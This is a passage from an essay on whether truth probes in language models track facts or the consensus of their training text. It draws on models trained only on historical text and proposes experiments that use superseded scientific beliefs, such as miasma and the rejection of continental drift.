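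Studies differ on how role-play alone changes probe readings. Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompting the model to play a character lowered the scores for every kind of statement, but lowered them least for the character's own false beliefs, by 0.91 compared with 1.88 for the matched falsehoods. They regard this as a small, selective shift. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, had four families of models play a European scholar in 1500. The models then labelled 41–89% of the period's false beliefs as true, up from 3–6%, and the probes' readings for these falsehoods moved towards "true" instead of away from it. Part of the difference may come from the chat format, which can raise or lower all of a probe's scores together.

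Ghosh also removed the truth directions from the models' activations. This reduced the persona's effect on the models' answers by at most 13%, so the models must have produced most of the scholar's answers without relying on those directions.

None of these experiments can separate truth from modern consensus. Llama's training text includes a century of physics written after most physicists had given up the aether, and nearly all of it implies that no such substance carries light. A direction that followed the facts and one that followed modern textbooks would both give the aether statement a low score. Asking the model to play Darwin doesn't remove those textbooks from its training. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that showing a modern model examples of period writing generally failed even to make it write in the style of the period. Further training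 on a few hundred examples worked better, but readers could still tell the imitations from real passages.

### Models trained only on old text

A better method is to train a model from scratch on text from before the experts changed their minds. Several groups have done this, mostly to help historians or to study forecasting. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model. Its training text contains 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913, nearly all from digitised library books.

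Talkie is larger, with 13 billion parameters, and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including newspapers, scientific journals and patents. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but on text from the web. Talkie does worse than its twin on standard tests. About half the gap disappears when they leave out questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930, and they attribute much of the rest to badly scanned text and differences in subject matter.

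These models do reflect their periods. Luo and colleagues measured how improbable several models rated the wording of descriptions of 2,344 events from between 1700 and 2025. The historical models rated descriptions of events after their cutoffs as increasingly improbable, whereas a modern Llama's scores stayed fairly flat. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give the highest probability to answers that fit a stated context between 1831 and 1930. Talkie's base version chose correctly on 44.0% of questions of knowledge and inference, and its twin on 34.1%. When filling gaps in period texts, they scored 39.5% and 18.2%. But nearly all the correct answers come from texts of the period, so a model can score well by repeating the period's mistakes.

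Later text is difficult to keep out entirely. An earlier version of Talkie could name the president of the United States in 1936 and some of the laws he signed, and the current one contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Modern editors add introductions and footnotes to old books, and library catalogues contain wrong dates. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a model of classical Chinese whose training text was meant to stop at 1840. The first attempt dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines, so it assigned the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. After extensive cleaning, the corpus still contained at least four whole books written after 1840, along with scattered modern notes. Liu found them by searching the text, and none of the tests on the trained model revealed them.

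Nobody seems to have published results from a truth probe on TypewriterLM or Talkie. Existing work on Talkie's internals is about other questions. In *Who does Talkie say it is?*, for example, Breen turned individual neurons up or down, asked the model who it was, and got answers such as an Egyptian "sin-cleanser". Both models are public, so anyone with enough computing power could run a truth probe on them.

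### An experiment with old errors

The experimenter would first fit a probe on statements whose truth was common knowledge in 1930 and still is, such as simple arithmetic and translations. Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities would need checking, because some of the countries didn't exist in 1930. The probe should use the base models, because Talkie's chat version learned partly from the ratings and conversation of Claude, a modern model, which could have given it modern opinions.

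The probe could then score false statements that differ in how the old texts treat them. Three examples illustrate the range.

Much nineteenth-century writing blamed cholera on bad air. Robert Koch identified the bacterium that causes it in the 1880s, and by 1913 doctors had abandoned the older theory. Most of TypewriterLM's text dates from before 1900, so the books that blame bad air may well outnumber those that mention the bacterium. Luo and colleagues have released their corpus, so an experimenter could count both.

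Alfred Wegener argued from 1912 that the continents had moved. He pointed out that the coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and that matching rocks and fossils occur on both sides of the Atlantic. Most English-speaking geologists still rejected the idea in 1930, partly because nobody could explain what force could move a continent. Talkie's training text should therefore contain both the expert consensus against Wegener and much of the evidence for his view.

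Until 1938, naturalists knew coelacanths only from fossils and believed these fish had died out with the dinosaurs. That year, a trawler caught one off South Africa. Text from before 1931 would have given a reader no good reason to expect this.

A truth direction should score these statements differently depending on what it follows:

| What the direction follows | "Bad air causes cholera" (TypewriterLM) | "The continents have never moved" (Talkie) | "Coelacanths are extinct" (either model) |
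|---|---|---|---|
| The number of texts that assert a claim | High, if the count favours bad air | High | High |
| The latest expert opinion in the text | Low | High | High |
| Coherence with all the evidence in the text | Low | Lower than the experts would put it | High |
| The facts | Low | Low | Low |

Corpus consensus could mean either of the first two rows. Ordinary test statements can't distinguish between them, but the cholera statement does. The statement about continents distinguishes expert opinion from the evidence the experts had.

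Only luck or leaked text could produce the last row. If a model trained on text from before 1931 marked "Coelacanths are extinct" as false, we should suspect that its corpus included a later document. Such statements are a useful check on the others, because a model that gets the coelacanth right through leaked text may have gotten moving continents right that way too.

A few statements would not settle whether the direction follows evidence or only agreement among writers. A high score for "The continents have never moved" would not show that the direction ignores evidence, because most geologists once drew the same conclusion from the same evidence. An experimenter would need hundreds of old errors, and historians to rate how strong the evidence against each one was at the date the model's training text ends. The most informative comparison would be among errors that the texts assert about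 equally often. If the errors with stronger evidence against them scored lower, the direction would be following something more than agreement among writers.

The modern twin would help to interpret a failure. It has presumably learned about plate tectonics from the web, so a good truth direction should give "The continents have never moved" a low score in the twin whichever of the four readings is correct. If it doesn't, models of this size and design may be too weak for the test, and we could conclude little from Talkie's scores. The statements should also use words that were common at the time, such as "bad air" rather than "airborne transmission", because Haller and colleagues found that probes work less well on unfamiliar phrasing.

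An experimenter could compare TypewriterLM and Talkie on questions that experts settled between 1913 and 1930. In 1913, many astronomers thought that the spiral nebulae were clouds of gas inside our own galaxy. Edwin Hubble showed in the 1920s that some of them were other galaxies. We would expect the statement that the spiral nebulae lie inside our galaxy to score higher in TypewriterLM than in Talkie on every reading except the last. A difference in that direction would confirm that the probe responds to what each corpus contains. If the scores were the same, the probe's result on the continents would be hard to trust.

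### Matters on which the texts were silent

Text can also lack a truth because nobody has discovered it yet. Specialists had long disagreed about whether the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, was true. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI system's proof of it. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving the problems exactly. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

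A system that could only repeat the consensus of its training text could not have produced this proof, since there was no consensus and no document contained the proof. AI systems are therefore not limited to producing what most writers already agree on. But this is only limited evidence about text-only models, because of what a proof is and how developers train these systems.

Coherence comes closest to truth in mathematical proof. A proof shows that a theorem follows from axioms, and whether one sentence follows from others depends only on relations among sentences. OpenAI also released a version of its proof for Lean, a program that checks each step against fixed rules without needing to observe anything. A system with no contact with the physical world could in principle find every proof that Lean would accept.

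Even in mathematics, coherence isn't quite enough for truth. Let A be the usual axioms for whole numbers, and add the claim that A is inconsistent. Kurt Gödel's work implies that if A is consistent, the enlarged system is too. The added claim is then false, so the enlarged system contains a falsehood but never contradicts itself. This is the isolation objection applied to pure mathematics. A proof establishes that its conclusion is true only if it starts from true axioms. Mathematicians have good axioms for arithmetic, and a model can learn them from textbooks, but there are no comparable axioms for deducing where Paris is.

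The other reason for caution is that these systems haven't learned only from text. Developers also train them on problems whose answers a program can check. The system makes many attempts, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. The marking doesn't depend on what anyone has written about the problem.

Krestnikov's experiments show why this matters. His models saw no advantage in the right way to expand brackets when all the wrong solutions followed a single wrong rule. For 3(2x + 5) − 4x, the right answer is 2x + 15 and the wrong rule gives 2x + 5. A checking program could set x to 1:

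| Expression | Value when x = 1 |
|---|---|
| 3(2x + 5) − 4x | 17 |
| 2x + 15 | 17 |
| 2x + 5 | 7 |

A single substitution shows that the rule is wrong, however many documents agree on it. Training on the program's verdicts would discourage the model from using the rule, which training it to predict those documents could not do. Unlike the methods that He and colleagues studied, which reward a model for consistent answers, a checker can reject an answer that the model gives every time.

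BonJour wanted a justified system of beliefs to include input that could count against its other beliefs, and an automatic checker supplies something like this. However, checkers cover only a narrow range of claims. Lean can check whether an argument is valid, and running a program shows what the program does, but neither can determine whether a fish is extinct. We also can't tell from the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture how much automatic checks helped the AI system and how much it could have done after learning from text alone.

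Talkie provides a small piece of evidence about training on text alone. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few examples of working programs in Python, a programming language that dates from 1991, and asked them to solve problems in it. The models solved some of the problems, though far fewer than models trained on the web, and every correct solution was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. One prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoding function by copying it and changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

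No book from 1930 explains how to do this in Python, but many explain that subtraction undoes addition, and some explain ciphers. So a model trained only on text can sometimes be right about something its training text never mentions, if the answer follows from things the text covers. The result is modest, because each model had 100 attempts at a problem and the researchers counted the problem as solved if any attempt worked. They didn't use the automatic check in training, but they did use it to pick out the successful attempts.

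Discoveries about the physical world would be a harder test. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The text would include one of the most important clues, the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit that had led Le Verrier to predict a planet that doesn't exist. Einstein's theory accounts for the drift exactly. But in 1906 the astronomer Hugo von Seeliger had explained it by supposing that enough dust lay near the Sun to pull Mercury off course, which left Newton's law unchanged. A model that prioritized coherence with existing physics might well have favored the dust explanation. Einstein's theory also predicted how far the Sun's gravity would bend starlight, and astronomers had to photograph the stars around the Sun during the 1919 eclipse to test this.
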